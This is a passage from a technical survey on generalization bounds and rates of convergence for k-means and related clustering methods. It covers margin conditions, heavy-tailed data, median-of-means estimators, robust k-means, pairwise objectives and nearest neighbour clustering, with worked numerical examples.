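Because the constants are explicit, we can calculate when the fast bound becomes useful. The best case for two centres is a pair of small clusters of equal mass at opposite ends of the ball. Then B is about 2M, r_0 is about M and κ is about 256. The second term alone contributes about 37,000M²/n to the bound on the expected excess risk. The ordinary bound from Rademacher complexity is 12M²/√n, which is smaller for samples of fewer than about nine million points.

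The bound also gets worse as the number of clusters grows. Because B and r_0 are at most 2M and p_min is at most 1/k, κ is at least 16k², and the bound is at least of order k³ · M²/n. Papers that quote Levrard's rate as k²/n leave out the dependence of p_min on k. Ignoring constants, k³/n is smaller than √(k/n) only when n exceeds k⁵, which is 100,000 for ten clusters and ten billion for a hundred. The estimate of k/n times the optimal risk for well-separated clusters suggests that most of this dependence on k is an artifact of the proof.

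### Near-ties between clusterings

The margin condition does not rule out near-ties. In the three-centre example, no mass lies within 0.5 of a boundary, so the condition holds for every δ. But the separation is δ/4, and the table shows a slow rate until n is about 1/δ².

Levrard proves that this difficulty is general. The result concerns the class of all distributions with densities and unique optimal centres that satisfy the margin condition with the same B and r_0 and whose p_min is at least 3/(4k). If ε may shrink in proportion to 1/√n, then for every method the worst expected excess risk in this class is at least a constant times M² · √(k^(1 − 4/d)/n). The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues therefore still holds in full under these restrictions. The upper bound is consistent with this, because it contains the factor 1/ε, and setting ε = 1/√n changes its rate from 1/n to 1/√n. It remains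 open whether the factor 1/ε is also right when ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

Li and Liu (2021), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Clustering*, sought fast rates without any margin condition. Their objective averages a measure of dissimilarity over pairs of points in the same cluster. They assume that the functions are bounded and that the logarithm of their covering numbers grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is now the accuracy of the net. They regard both assumptions as mild and note that k-means satisfies the second. They derive an excess risk bound of order k²/n, which improves to k/n if each point belongs to exactly one cluster, with both rates holding up to logarithmic factors.

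The three-centre example contradicts these rates as stated. Their objective equals (1 − δ)²/8 when the light pair is kept together and (1 + δ)²/8 when the heavy pair is. With δ = 1/√n, the sample again leads to the wrong choice about 16 per cent of the time, and the excess risk is then δ/2 = 1/(2√n). For large n, this exceeds C(log n)^k/n for any constants C and k. Yet the functions are bounded, and because there are only four possible data points, their covering numbers are bounded by constants that do not depend on n. Fast rates therefore need a further condition besides small covering numbers, such as the link between variance and excess risk that Antos, Györfi and György assumed.

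### Rates measured on real data

Nobody can check a margin condition directly on real data, because it refers to the optimal centres of the population. But one can treat a large data set as the population, cluster random samples from it and observe how fast the excess risk falls. Bucarelli and colleagues did this with four public data sets: mushroom descriptions, images of handwritten digits (MNIST), colours of skin and non-skin pixels, and forest cover records. They scaled each data set by its diameter so that all points fit into the unit ball.

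For k = 10, 20, 30 and 50, they drew five samples at each size, doubling from 64 to 4,096 points. They chose starting centres at random, favouring points far from the centres already chosen, and improved them with the usual alternating procedure. To estimate the excess risk, they computed the cost of the final centres on the whole data set and subtracted the lowest cost found in ten runs on all the data. They then fitted c · k^a/n^b to these estimates. In the worst-case theory, both exponents are 0.5. Overall, the fits for clustering with points as centres gave about k^0.44/n^0.52. The table shows the fits for k-means and the excess risk they imply for ten centres and 4,096 points.

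| Data set | Points | Dimensions | c | Exponent of k | Exponent of n | Fitted excess risk, k = 10, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 112 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.0035 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0040 |
| Skin colours | 245,057 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.00012 |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 54 | 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.00014 |

Other powers of the distance gave similar exponents, as did clustering with subspaces, where the exponent of n was between 0.48 and 0.54. Bucarelli and colleagues had considered that convergence might be faster if the clusters were well separated or if the true number of clusters was below k. They conclude that these favourable conditions did not arise and that the theoretical rates are nearly optimal in practice.

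Quadrupling the sample roughly halved the excess risk on all four data sets, and doubling the number of centres raised it by between a third and two fifths. √(k/n) is therefore a useful guide to how the excess risk scales when planning a sample of a few thousand points.

The exponent cannot stay near 0.5 indefinitely. Each of the four populations is a finite data set, so the theorem of Antos, Györfi and György for finitely many points applies, and the excess risk of the exact minimizer must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n. The fit describes smaller samples, before this rate appears. In the three-centre example, the exponent was also about 0.47 over a hundredfold increase in n before the 1/n rate appeared. With 10 to 50 centres, real data probably have many local minima with almost the same risk, and each keeps the rate slow until the sample is large enough to distinguish it from the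 best one. A distribution may therefore satisfy a margin condition and still produce an exponent near 0.5 at 4,096 points.

The fit also gives more weight to the small samples, because Bucarelli and colleagues minimized the sum of squared errors. If the excess risk falls as 1/√n, it is eight times as large at 64 points as at 4,096, so the same percentage error counts 64 times as much at 64 points. A change of slope among the largest samples would therefore hardly affect the fitted exponents. With 50 centres, a sample of 64 points has barely more than one point per centre, far from the situation that the fast-rate theorems describe.

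Imperfect optimization could also hide a faster rate, because the error from stopping at a local minimum need not vanish as n grows. Suppose the statistical part of the excess risk falls as 1/n and optimization adds a constant equal to the statistical part at n = 512. The sum then falls by a factor of eight between 64 and 4,096 points, exactly as 1/√n does. The two curves have different shapes, but the exponent of a single power law doesn't capture the difference. For some of the subspace problems, the excess risks are also tiny, with c as low as 3 · 10⁻⁹. Bucarelli and colleagues used gradient descent for the fit, and squared errors on that scale produce very small gradients, so the exponents may partly reflect the starting values.

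The experiment is more informative about the constants. For ten centres and 4,096 points in the unit ball, the elementary bound 6k/√n on the expected excess risk is 0.94. The fitted values in the table are about 240 to 8,000 times smaller. On these data sets, the worst-case theory predicted the exponents well, but using its constants to choose a sample size would mean collecting far too many points.

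## Unbounded and heavy-tailed data

The k-means bounds so far assume that the data lie in a ball of known radius T, and they grow with T². Even Gaussian data are not confined to any ball. With heavy-tailed data, where very large values are rare but not negligible, a bigger ball does not solve the problem.

Klochkov and colleagues show why with a small example. Let k = 2, and for a sample of n points, let the distribution put mass 1/n on √n and the rest on 0. The best centres are 0 and √n, with a risk of zero. A sample misses the point √n with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 0.37 for large n. Every sample point is then 0, so there is no reason in the data to place a centre anywhere else. With both centres at 0, the empirical risk is 0 and the population risk is (1/n) · (√n)² = 1.

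More than a third of all samples therefore have an excess risk of 1, however large n is. The second moment E X² equals 1 for every n, so no bound that depends only on n, k and the variance can tend to zero. The bound for bounded data, 6kT²/√n, still holds, but it becomes 12√n because T² = n. But with a single centre and the same distribution, the expected excess risk of the sample mean is, by Linder's formula, the variance divided by n, which is less than 1/n.

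Pollard's consistency theorem still holds, because it concerns one fixed distribution, while the distribution in the example changes with n. If the far point's mass stays at 1/1,000 and its position at √1,000, a sample of 1,000 points still misses it 37 per cent of the time, but a sample of 10,000 misses it only about once in 22,000 attempts. No single sample size is large enough for all distributions with variance 1, so a guarantee at finite n needs a further assumption.

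### Four or more moments

The k-means loss is a squared distance, so its variance depends on the fourth power of the distance, and a finite fourth moment is the natural assumption for estimating risks by averages. Telgarsky and Dasgupta (2013), in *Moment-based Uniform Deviation Bounds for k-means and Friends*, assume a known bound on the moments E‖X − μ‖^l for all l up to some q ≥ 4, where μ is the population mean. They consider only centres whose empirical or population risk is at most some value c. If c is the variance of the data, which is the risk of a single centre at the mean, these centres include the output of any reasonable algorithm.

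Restricting the centres to those with cost at most c makes the far region manageable. Take a ball that holds at least a quarter of the probability. If every centre were more than 2√c away from it, the points in the ball alone would contribute more than c to the cost, so at least one centre lies within 2√c of the ball. A point's loss is at most its squared distance to that centre, which for points far enough out is at most 4‖x − μ‖². This function bounds the loss of every candidate clustering in the far region, and the moment assumption makes its average there small. The remaining points lie inside a large ball, where a standard covering argument applies. Telgarsky and Dasgupta call the bound on the far region an outer bracket and trace it to Pollard's consistency proof.

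A larger ball reduces the neglected cost but increases the losses inside. Balancing the two gives a uniform deviation of order

n^(−1/2 + min(1/4, 2/q)),

up to logarithms. With between four and eight moments this is n^(−1/4), and it approaches 1/√n only as q grows. The constants are also large. For a standard Gaussian on the line, two centres and a million points, the four-moment version bounds the deviation by about 165, although the risks concerned are at most about 1.

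### Normalized losses

A bound of the form |R_n(C) − R(C)| ≤ ε depends on the unit of measurement, since changing from metres to centimetres multiplies every risk by 10,000. Replacing ε by εσ², where σ² = E‖X − μ‖² is the variance, fixes the units but still fails for centres very far away, whose risks and errors grow without limit. Bachem, Lucic and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Deviation Bounds for Unbounded Loss Functions like k-Means*, allow the error to grow with the risk itself:

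|R_n(C) − R(C)| ≤ (ε/2) · (σ² + R(C)) for every set C of k centres.

This is the same as an error of ε for the normalized loss

f_C(x) = 2ℓ_C(x)/(σ² + R(C)).

The normalization works because a single function bounds all the normalized losses. Applying the triangle inequality for squared distances twice shows that f_C(x) is at most 8 + 4‖x − μ‖²/σ² for every set of centres C, however distant. The mean square of this bounding function is 16(8 + K), where the kurtosis K = E‖X − μ‖⁴/σ⁴ is a unit-free measure of how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, K is 3 in one dimension and 5/3 in three.

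Bachem and colleagues prove that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if K is finite and

n ≥ 12,800 · (8 + K)/(ε²δ) · (3 + 30k(d + 4) · log(6k) + log(1/δ)).

For centres with a risk of at most σ², the deviation thus falls as 1/√n instead of n^(−1/4), with the same number of moments that Telgarsky and Dasgupta assume. The two-point example does not contradict the theorem, because K is about n in that example and the theorem then requires far more than n points.

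The theorem's weakness is the factor 1/δ. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the required sample by 10,000. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for averages of heavy-tailed numbers. Suppose a distribution puts mass δ/n on the value σ√(n/δ) and the rest on 0, so that its variance is about σ². With probability about δ, a sample of n points contains the large value, which moves the sample mean by σ/√(nδ).

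### Median of means

Estimating the mean with the median-of-means estimator avoids this problem. The estimator divides the sample into L blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the L averages. One huge value then distorts only one block's average and hardly moves the median.

Each block has n/L points, so the standard deviation of its average is σ√(L/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the average is more than two standard deviations from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the blocks are. Since the blocks are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−L/8). With L = 8 log(1/δ) blocks the failure probability is at most δ, and the error is at most

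2σ√(L/n) = σ · √(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Each block's mean only has to be accurate with probability 3/4, and finite variance is enough to ensure this. Taking the median of the block means then makes the probability of failure exponentially small in the number of blocks. The table compares this guarantee with the one Chebyshev's inequality gives for the ordinary mean.

| Failure probability δ | Blocks | Error bound, ordinary mean (units of σ/√n) | Error bound, median of means (units of σ/√n) |
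|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 | 100 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111 | 1,000 | 21 |

At 99 per cent confidence, the ordinary mean has a slightly better guarantee than the median of means. The median of means is worth using when the probability of failure must be much lower than 1 per cent, or when a statement must hold for very many candidates at once.

### Two moments and the lightest cluster

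To cluster with this estimator, one computes the block averages for each candidate set of centres and chooses the set with the lowest median. Klochkov and colleagues apply it to the loss minus ‖x‖², a term that is the same for all centres and that the Rademacher calculation also removed. The remaining loss grows only linearly in ‖x‖, so its variance is finite whenever E‖X‖² is. Two finite moments are therefore enough to compare clusterings, but estimating the risk of a single clustering at a known rate requires more.

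The variance also depends on how far the centres lie from the population mean, and cluster sizes limit this distance. An optimal centre is the mean of its cluster, so the centre of a cluster of mass p lies within σ/√p of the population mean. The two-point example reaches this limit, with p = 1/n and a centre at √n. All optimal centres therefore lie within σ/√p_min of the population mean, where p_min is again the mass of the lightest optimal cluster.

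Klochkov and colleagues assume that the user knows p_min, and they search only among centres whose clusters each contain at least a share p_min/2 of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then at most a constant times

σ² · ( (log n)² · √(k/(n·p_min)) + √(log(1/δ)/(n·p_min)) ).

In d dimensions, the bound σ² · √((kd + log(1/δ))/(n·p_min)) also holds, without the logarithm of n. Using only the greatest possible length of a centre would give a factor of 1/p_min instead of 1/√p_min. The improvement comes from showing that at least one centre lies near the population mean. Only points far from the mean are therefore assigned to a distant centre, and such points are rare.

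The quantity n·p_min is the expected number of sample points in the lightest cluster. In the two-point example it equals 1, and the bound is of order σ², which is the correct order. Consistency holds even for distributions that change with n, as long as n·p_min tends to infinity and the variance stays bounded. If all clusters have equal mass, p_min is 1/k and the bound is of order σ²k/√n, up to logarithms. This resembles the linear bound for bounded data, but with T² replaced by the variance, which can be much smaller.

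No method can improve on the factor 1/√(n·p_min) in general. The proof moves the near-tie from the three-centre example into the tails. It uses four centres on the line and puts mass 1 − p on 0. A pair of points lies on each side, at distances 1/(2√p) and 1/√p from 0. The right pair has total mass p(1 + η)/2 and the left pair p(1 − η)/2. The optimal solution puts one centre at 0, two on the heavier pair, and one between the points of the lighter pair. Giving two centres to the lighter pair instead raises the risk by η/16. This increase doesn't depend on p, because the pairs lie further out when p is smaller. Only about np sample points fall in the pairs, so their counts cannot reliably show which pair is heavier when η is about 1/√(np). For every method, some distribution therefore gives an excess risk of at least σ²/(60√(n·p_min)) with probability at least 1/4. Klochkov and colleagues leave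 the best dependence on k and d open.

In practice p_min is unknown. The estimator can also be analysed without the constraint on cluster sizes, in which case a radius r replaces the factor σ/√p_min. Let Δ be the amount by which the lowest possible risk falls when the number of centres rises from k − 1 to k. The radius r must be large enough that points further than r from the mean contribute at most Δ/64 to the variance. Choosing k too high therefore weakens the guarantee, because the last centre then reduces the risk only slightly, which makes Δ small and r large.

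These results concern exact minimizers of a median, and Klochkov and colleagues give no procedure for finding them. Paul, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Concentration Bounds toward a Unified Framework for Robust Clustering*, propose a practical one. Each step finds the block whose average loss is the median and moves the centres slightly to reduce the loss on that block. A step takes about as much computation as one of ordinary k-means, but the procedure can stop at a local minimum. Their theory allows outliers of any size and origin but assumes that the remaining points are bounded, so it covers contaminated samples and not heavy-tailed populations. This distinction matters in practice because a few distant points may be either recording errors or a genuine small cluster.

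### Separating confidence from complexity

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, combine the median of means with the normalized losses of Bachem and colleagues. They assume that the normalized losses have a bounded q-th central moment v for some q between 1 and 2. Since the loss is a squared distance, this requires slightly more than two moments of the data, and q = 2 corresponds to four. The sufficient sample size is of order

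(v/ε^q)^(1/(q − 1)) · ( dk · log k · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ).

For q = 2 the first factor is v/ε². In the theorem of Bachem and colleagues, 1/δ multiplies the complexity term dk · log k, so lowering δ requires more additional data when there are more centres or dimensions. Here δ enters only through log(1/δ), which is added to the complexity term. The result also bounds the true risk of any centres, using the same data that was used to find them. With probability at least 1 − δ, R(C) lies within a factor of 1 ± ε of the median-of-means estimate, after an allowance of εσ²/2 on either side.

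The theorem describes how the required sample size grows, but its constants are too large for it to be used to choose a sample size. The number of blocks must be at least 2 · 8,000² · log(8e/δ), which is more than 390 million for every δ and about a billion for δ = 0.01. With q = 2, each block must contain at least 102,400 · v/ε² points, or about ten million if v = 1 and ε = 0.1. For these values and δ = 0.01, the whole sample must contain about 10,000 trillion points.

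The table below applies the theorems to ten clusters and a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with ε = 0.1. The second row uses another theorem by Bachem and colleagues, for data with more moments, and the last row sets v = 1.

| Estimate and source | Moments of the data | Points for δ = 1 in 100 (trillions) | Points for δ = 1 in 1,000,000 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, Bachem and colleagues | 4 | 11 | 110,000 |
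| Ordinary average, Bachem and colleagues | 8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Median of means, Høgsgaard and Paudice | 4 | 10,000 | 22,000 |

With only four moments, the median of means requires a smaller sample than the ordinary average once δ is below about one in 200,000. With eight moments, the ordinary average avoids most of the dependence on δ and requires a far smaller sample than either method does with four. Høgsgaard and Paudice say they did not optimize their constants and attribute the constants' size to the proof technique. At ten clusters, the complexity term, which reflects the difficulty of clustering, would alone call for about 25 million blocks, but it does not determine the total.

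### Only a first moment

The expectation of the loss minus ‖x‖² is finite whenever E‖X‖ is. One can therefore define optimal centres for distributions with infinite variance, by minimizing

E[ min over j of ‖X − c_j‖² − ‖X‖² ].

Blanchard and colleagues show that a finite expectation, which is enough for the sample mean to converge, is not enough for k-means with two or more centres.

The main example is a symmetric distribution on the line with P(|X| ≥ t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. Its variance is infinite, but all moments below the second are finite. With k = 2, the unique best centres are −2 and 2, where the objective is −4. With probability one, the centres computed from the sample do not converge to these values, because at infinitely many sample sizes n, one of the sample centres is further from zero than a constant times √n/log n.

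The cause is a single extreme observation that forms its own cluster. Giving the largest observation its own centre lowers the empirical objective by about its square divided by n. Splitting the data at 0 lowers it by about 4, so isolating the largest point is better once its size exceeds 2√n. As n grows, the probability of this approaches 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22 per cent. The other centre is then assigned nearly all the data and is close to 0, so neither centre is near −2 or 2. The population objective of such a pair is about −2 wherever the distant centre lies, so the excess stays at about 2.

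In other cases, no best centres exist. Suppose the same distribution is lopsided, with only a share s < 1/4 of its mass on the positive side. The objective then keeps improving as one centre moves off towards minus infinity, and it approaches a limit that no pair of centres reaches. The objective at the sample's centres does not converge to this limit. At infinitely many sample sizes, the largest positive observation forms a cluster by itself, which leaves the objective at least 4(1 − 2s) above the limit. For s = 0.1 the gap is at least 3.2, compared with a limit of −6.16. For other distributions the objective has no lower bound, and Blanchard and colleagues know of no useful notion of consistency for them.

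Requiring every cluster to contain a minimum number of sample points restores consistency. If the minimum is a fixed share α of the sample, a centre can be no further from the origin than 1/α times the data points' average distance from it, and that average converges. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the sample's centres converge to an optimal set if the distribution has a density, optimal centres exist, and α is below the mass of the lightest cluster in some optimal clustering. That mass is usually unknown. The objective still converges to its lowest possible value under a weaker requirement, where the minimum is at least (log n)⁴ points but grows more slowly than n. Some centres may then diverge to infinity, but the others approach an optimal solution with fewer centres.

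The weaker requirement is mild only for very large samples. With a million points, each cluster must contain about 36,000. With 10,000 points, each must contain about 7,200, which is impossible with two or more clusters. The objective converges in probability if the minimum cluster size grows faster than (log n)², and nobody knows the smallest minimum that suffices.

Blanchard and colleagues draw a practical rule from this for users of ordinary k-means. If all clusters are of roughly similar size, each centre is close to a population centre. If some clusters are moderately small, the user can discard them and trust the others. If one cluster is extremely small, all the centres may be wrong, even those of the large clusters. The user may not notice this problem, because the usual alternating algorithm does not always find the exact minimizer. In early simulations with that algorithm, Blanchard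 and colleagues found that extreme points sometimes did not end up in clusters of their own, which hid the statistical failure.

### Distributionally robust k-means

The methods so far change how one estimates the risk from the sample. Malik and colleagues instead assume that the sample may misrepresent the population, and look for centres that do well on every distribution close to the sample. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Distributionally robust k-means chooses the centres C that minimize the worst-case risk, which is the highest risk of C on any distribution within a distance r of the sample.

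The guarantee is simple. If the population lies within r of the sample, the population risk of the chosen centres is at most their worst-case risk. Its size is easy to bound, because moving a point changes its distance to the nearest centre by no more than the length of the move. Hence, for every C,

√R(C) ≤ √R_n(C) + r.

This inequality also holds for ordinary k-means centres. The robust centres have the lowest worst-case risk, but they give the same kind of protection, which depends entirely on r.

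In the two-point example, a sample of zeros lies at distance exactly 1 from the population, because mass 1/n has to move a distance of √n. With r = 1, the worst-case risk of two centres at 0 is 1, which equals their true risk. But the method cannot locate the missing point, and it leaves both centres at 0. The user would also need to know in advance that r = 1 was needed.

For independent samples in more than four dimensions, Malik and colleagues quote a theorem that a radius of order n^(−1/d) is enough with high probability. The theorem assumes that E exp(‖X‖^a) is finite for some a > 2, which excludes even Gaussian data. The radius also shrinks so slowly that halving it in 80 dimensions takes about 10²⁴ times as much data, whereas the uniform bounds for bounded data do not depend on the dimension. If a share s of the sample consists of outliers from another distribution at distance D, the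 radius must grow by at least D√s, which is 0.22D when s is 5 per cent.

The algorithm for computing the centres fixes a parameter γ > 1 in place of r, and smaller values of γ give more protection. It assigns each point to several centres with weights, pushes the point away from the weighted average of those centres, and then recomputes each centre as a weighted mean of the displaced points. As γ grows, the displacement shrinks to zero and the method reduces to the ordinary algorithm. No round raises the objective, but convergence has been proved only to a local minimum, and only from a starting point close to it.

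Malik and colleagues tested the method on small, corrupted samples. In one experiment they reduced 500 images of handwritten digits to 80 dimensions, added noise to 2.5 per cent of them, and flagged the points furthest from their cluster centres as outliers. The robust method found all the corrupted images in every reported run, compared with an average of 46 per cent for ordinary k-means and 96 per cent for a version that trims outliers. With 1,000 images, 5 per cent of them corrupted, and 20 clusters, the trimming method found 98 per cent and the robust method 89 per cent.

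Malik and colleagues set γ by hand and measured outlier detection and agreement with labels instead of population risk, so these tests do not check the guarantee. On 2,000 images of clothing, 40 per cent corrupted, the robust method averaged 84 per cent accuracy and ordinary k-means averaged 63 per cent. The robust method's best run reached 87 per cent and that of k-means reached 85 per cent, so most of the average gain came from avoiding poor local minima.

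## Objectives defined on pairs of points or on whole partitions

In k-means, k-median and subspace clustering, each point contributes its own loss once the centres are fixed, and the risk is an average of these losses. Other criteria compare the points with one another. Let D(x, x′) measure how dissimilar two points are, and let G be a partition of the space into k cells. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, the pairwise risk of G is

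W(G) = E[ D(X, X′) · 1{X and X′ lie in the same cell of G} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The empirical version averages over all pairs in the sample:

W_n(G) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) D(X_i, X_j) · 1{X_i and X_j lie in the same cell of G}.

This criterion doesn't use centres, so it also works for objects that have no mean, such as strings of text. Statisticians call an average over all pairs a U-statistic of degree two. Clémençon (2011), in *On U-processes and clustering performance*, used the theory of such averages to prove a uniform convergence bound for W.

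Clémençon presents squared Euclidean distance as the standard k-means setting, but different partitions can minimise the k-means risk and the pairwise criterion W. A cell of mass p whose points have mean squared distance σ² from its centre adds pσ² to the k-means risk and 2p²σ² to W, so W penalises large cells more heavily. Suppose P puts mass 0.45 on each of 0 and 1 and mass 0.1 on 3, and let k = 2. Grouping 0 with 1 gives a k-means risk of 0.225 and a W of 0.405, while grouping 1 with 3 gives 0.327 and 0.36. The first grouping minimises the k-means risk, and the second minimises W. Kim and Lim (2025), in *Strong Consistency of Sparse K-means Clustering*, note that the equivalence with k-means requires dividing each cluster's sum by the cluster's size, which Clémençon's framework leaves out.

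### From dependent pairs to independent ones

A sample of 10,000 points contains about 50 million pairs, but each point belongs to 9,999 of them. Pairs that share a point are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to an average over all pairs.

Hoeffding also solved this problem. The six pairs among four points split into three pairings: 12 with 34, 13 with 24, and 14 with 23. The two pairs in each pairing share no points, and the average over all six pairs equals the average of the three pairing averages. In general, for even n, each ordering of the sample gives n/2 disjoint and therefore independent pairs, and W_n(G) is the average over all orderings of the averages over these pairs.

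The largest deviation of an average is at most the average of the largest deviations, and every ordering of the sample has the same distribution. The expected uniform deviation of W_n is therefore at most that of an ordinary average over n/2 independent pairs. Symmetrization and the bounded-differences inequality then apply as they do for k-means, with each pair treated as one data point.

Let Rad be the expected largest signed average of D(X_i, X_(i+n/2)) · 1{both points lie in C}, in absolute value, over all cells C of the allowed partitions. If D is at most B within every cell, Clémençon's theorem bounds the excess risk over the best allowed partition, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

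4k · Rad + 2Bk · √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

The VC dimension of a class of cells is the size of the largest set of points from which cells in the class can pick out every subset. If the cells come from a class of finite VC dimension V and D is a power of a norm, then Rad is of order √(V/n) and the excess risk falls as k · √(V/n).

For ten cells, a million points and 99 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 0.061B. That is large for this criterion, because if the ten cells are equally likely, two random points share one with probability 1/10, and the risk is below 0.1B. The term contains a factor of k because Clémençon bounds each cell's error separately and adds the k bounds. But two points can share only one cell, so a pair contributes at most B. Applying the bounded-differences inequality to the whole partition therefore removes the factor and reduces the term to 0.0061B. The first term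 also improves, because k cells can divide n points in at most (n + 1)^(kV) ways by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, and the union bound then gives a complexity of order B · √(kV · log n/n).

Clémençon also gives a finer decomposition, in which W_n(G) − W(G) is an average over single points plus a remainder of order 1/n. This uses all n points instead of n/2 pairs, but the rate is still 1/√n.

Computing W_n for n = 1,000,000 points means averaging over 500 billion pairs. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015) proved in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* that averaging over a number of randomly drawn pairs proportional to n preserves the rate 1/√n. Using all the pairs in a subsample is less accurate. A subsample of about 1,400 points has a million pairs, but its error is of order 1/√1,400, some 27 times as large as 1/√n. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026)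 studies the same clustering risk for decentralized learning, where no single machine holds all the data.

For unbounded dissimilarities, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Robust estimation of U-statistics*, adapted the median of means to pairs of points. They divide the sample into blocks. For each pair of blocks, they average the cost over all pairs of points with one point in each block, then take the median of these averages. This takes 384 blocks at 99 per cent confidence. If the pair cost has finite variance, the median gives the kind of guarantee for a fixed partition that the ordinary average gives only when costs are bounded.

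### When every partition is allowed

The restriction on the cells is essential. If a cell may have any shape and P is continuous, some cell contains exactly the sampled pairs with sign +1. Rad is then at least half the mean dissimilarity, no matter how large the sample is.

*Nearest Neighbor Clustering* (Bubeck and von Luxburg, 2009) shows the consequence in an example with two perfect clusters. Points are uniformly distributed on the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. Two points have similarity 1 if they lie in the same interval and 0 otherwise. The quality function to minimize is the average similarity between a point of the first cluster and a point of the second, counted over all ordered pairs of points in the space. Separating the two intervals gives the optimal value, 0.

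Another clustering labels every sample point correctly but puts all unsampled points between 0.5 and 1 in the second cluster. Its empirical value is also 0, so it minimises the empirical criterion. In the population, a quarter of the mass lies in the left half of the first interval and another quarter in the wrongly labelled right half, so the true value is 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16 for every n.

All the sample labels in this example are correct, and giving each new point the label of its nearest sample point would repair the clustering. The example therefore shows only that the sample cannot determine how to extend a clustering, not that the sample labels overfit. Bubeck and von Luxburg argue more broadly by analogy with classification, where consistency requires the number of candidate labellings of n points to grow more slowly than exponentially, but an unrestricted search over the sample has k^n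 candidates.

k-means escapes the problem even though its definition allows every partition. The best partition always assigns points to their nearest centre, so only partitions of this form matter. For 1,000 points in the plane and three clusters, there are about 10^477 labellings, but at most 10^27 of them come from three centres. Criteria based on similarities between points have no such property in general.

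Unrestricted assignment can also be harmless when the objects form a fixed, finite set. Buhmann and Held (1999), in *Model selection in clustering by uniform convergence bounds*, studied co-occurrence data, such as counts of which words appear in which documents. Each object has a histogram of features, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a feature under the profile of the object's cluster. With 30 objects and five clusters, there are 5^30 assignments. The logarithm of that number is only 48, and it does not grow as more co-occurrences arrive. Buhmann and Held covered the class of losses with a finite set and bounded every member with Bernstein's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but uses the variance. From this they derived a limit on how finely an annealing algorithm may split the data. In simulations with five true groups, 800 observations were too few to support five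 clusters, while with 1,600 or 2,000 the limit prevented the algorithm from finding more than five.

### Nearest neighbour clustering

Bubeck and von Luxburg's remedy is to restrict the candidates before optimizing. Their algorithm, nearest neighbour clustering, works as follows.

1. Draw m seed points at random from the sample, with m of order log n.
2. Assign every other sample point to its nearest seed, which divides the sample into m small cells.
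3. List all k^m ways of giving each small cell one of k cluster labels, and discard those with a cluster below a minimum size.
4. Compute the quality function for each remaining labelling and keep the best.

A new point receives the label of its nearest seed. For 10,000 points and three clusters, nine seeds give 19,683 candidate labelings. The algorithm can check them all, so it finds the exact minimum within its class.

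The consistency theorem has three main requirements. First, the empirical quality of each fixed candidate must converge to its true quality fast enough to survive a union bound over all candidates. Second, the true quality must change little when only a small share of the points change label. Third, m must tend to infinity, so that the small cells can approximate any reasonable partition. The minimum cluster size must also satisfy the first two requirements, and the threshold on the sample, a_n, must approach the population threshold a slowly from above. For k-means on bounded data and for several criteria based on similarities, the conditions on m and a_n reduce to

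m² · log n/(n · (a_n − a)²) → 0.

One of these criteria is the normalized cut, which divides each cluster's similarity to the rest of the data by the total similarity of its points and adds up the ratios. It requires the minimum size because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Clémençon's theorem does not cover the normalized cut, because a sum of ratios is not an average over pairs and its empirical value is biased. Spectral clustering, the usual method for normalized cuts, solves a relaxation of the problem. Its results converge under certain conditions, but not necessarily to a partition with the lowest normalized cut.

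The guarantee for nearest neighbour clustering is asymptotic, and the approximation improves slowly with so few cells. In the plane, halving the width of the small cells takes four times as many seeds. If m = log n, the sample must then grow from n to n⁴, or from a million points to 10^24. Leaving aside the minimum size, the statistical condition would allow many more seeds, as long as m stays well below √(n/log n), which is about 270 for a million points. The search limits m, since even 14 seeds and ten clusters give 10^14 labellings. Bubeck and von Luxburg report that with log n seeds, a branch-and-bound search, which rules out many labellings at once, ran in roughly the same time as other clustering algorithms. They also report objective values comparable to those of k-means and spectral clustering.

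### Missing entries

Recent work extends uniform convergence to variants of k-means with a modified loss. For data with missing entries, Guan (2026), in *Statistical Properties of k-means Clustering for Data Missing Completely at Random*, analyses the loss

min over j of Σ_t r_t · (x_t − c_jt)²,

where r_t is 1 if coordinate t of the point is present and 0 if it is missing. For data in a ball of radius T, the uniform deviation is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

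(T²/√n) · ( 4k(√d + 2) + 4√2 · √log(1/δ) ).

For ten clusters, 100 coordinates, a million points, T = 1 and 99 per cent confidence, the two terms in the large bracket are 480 and 12, so the bound is 0.49. The excess risk is then bounded by twice that, 0.98, which is hardly informative because a single centre at the origin has a risk of at most 1. For complete data, the elementary bound 6k/√n on the expected excess risk is 0.06.

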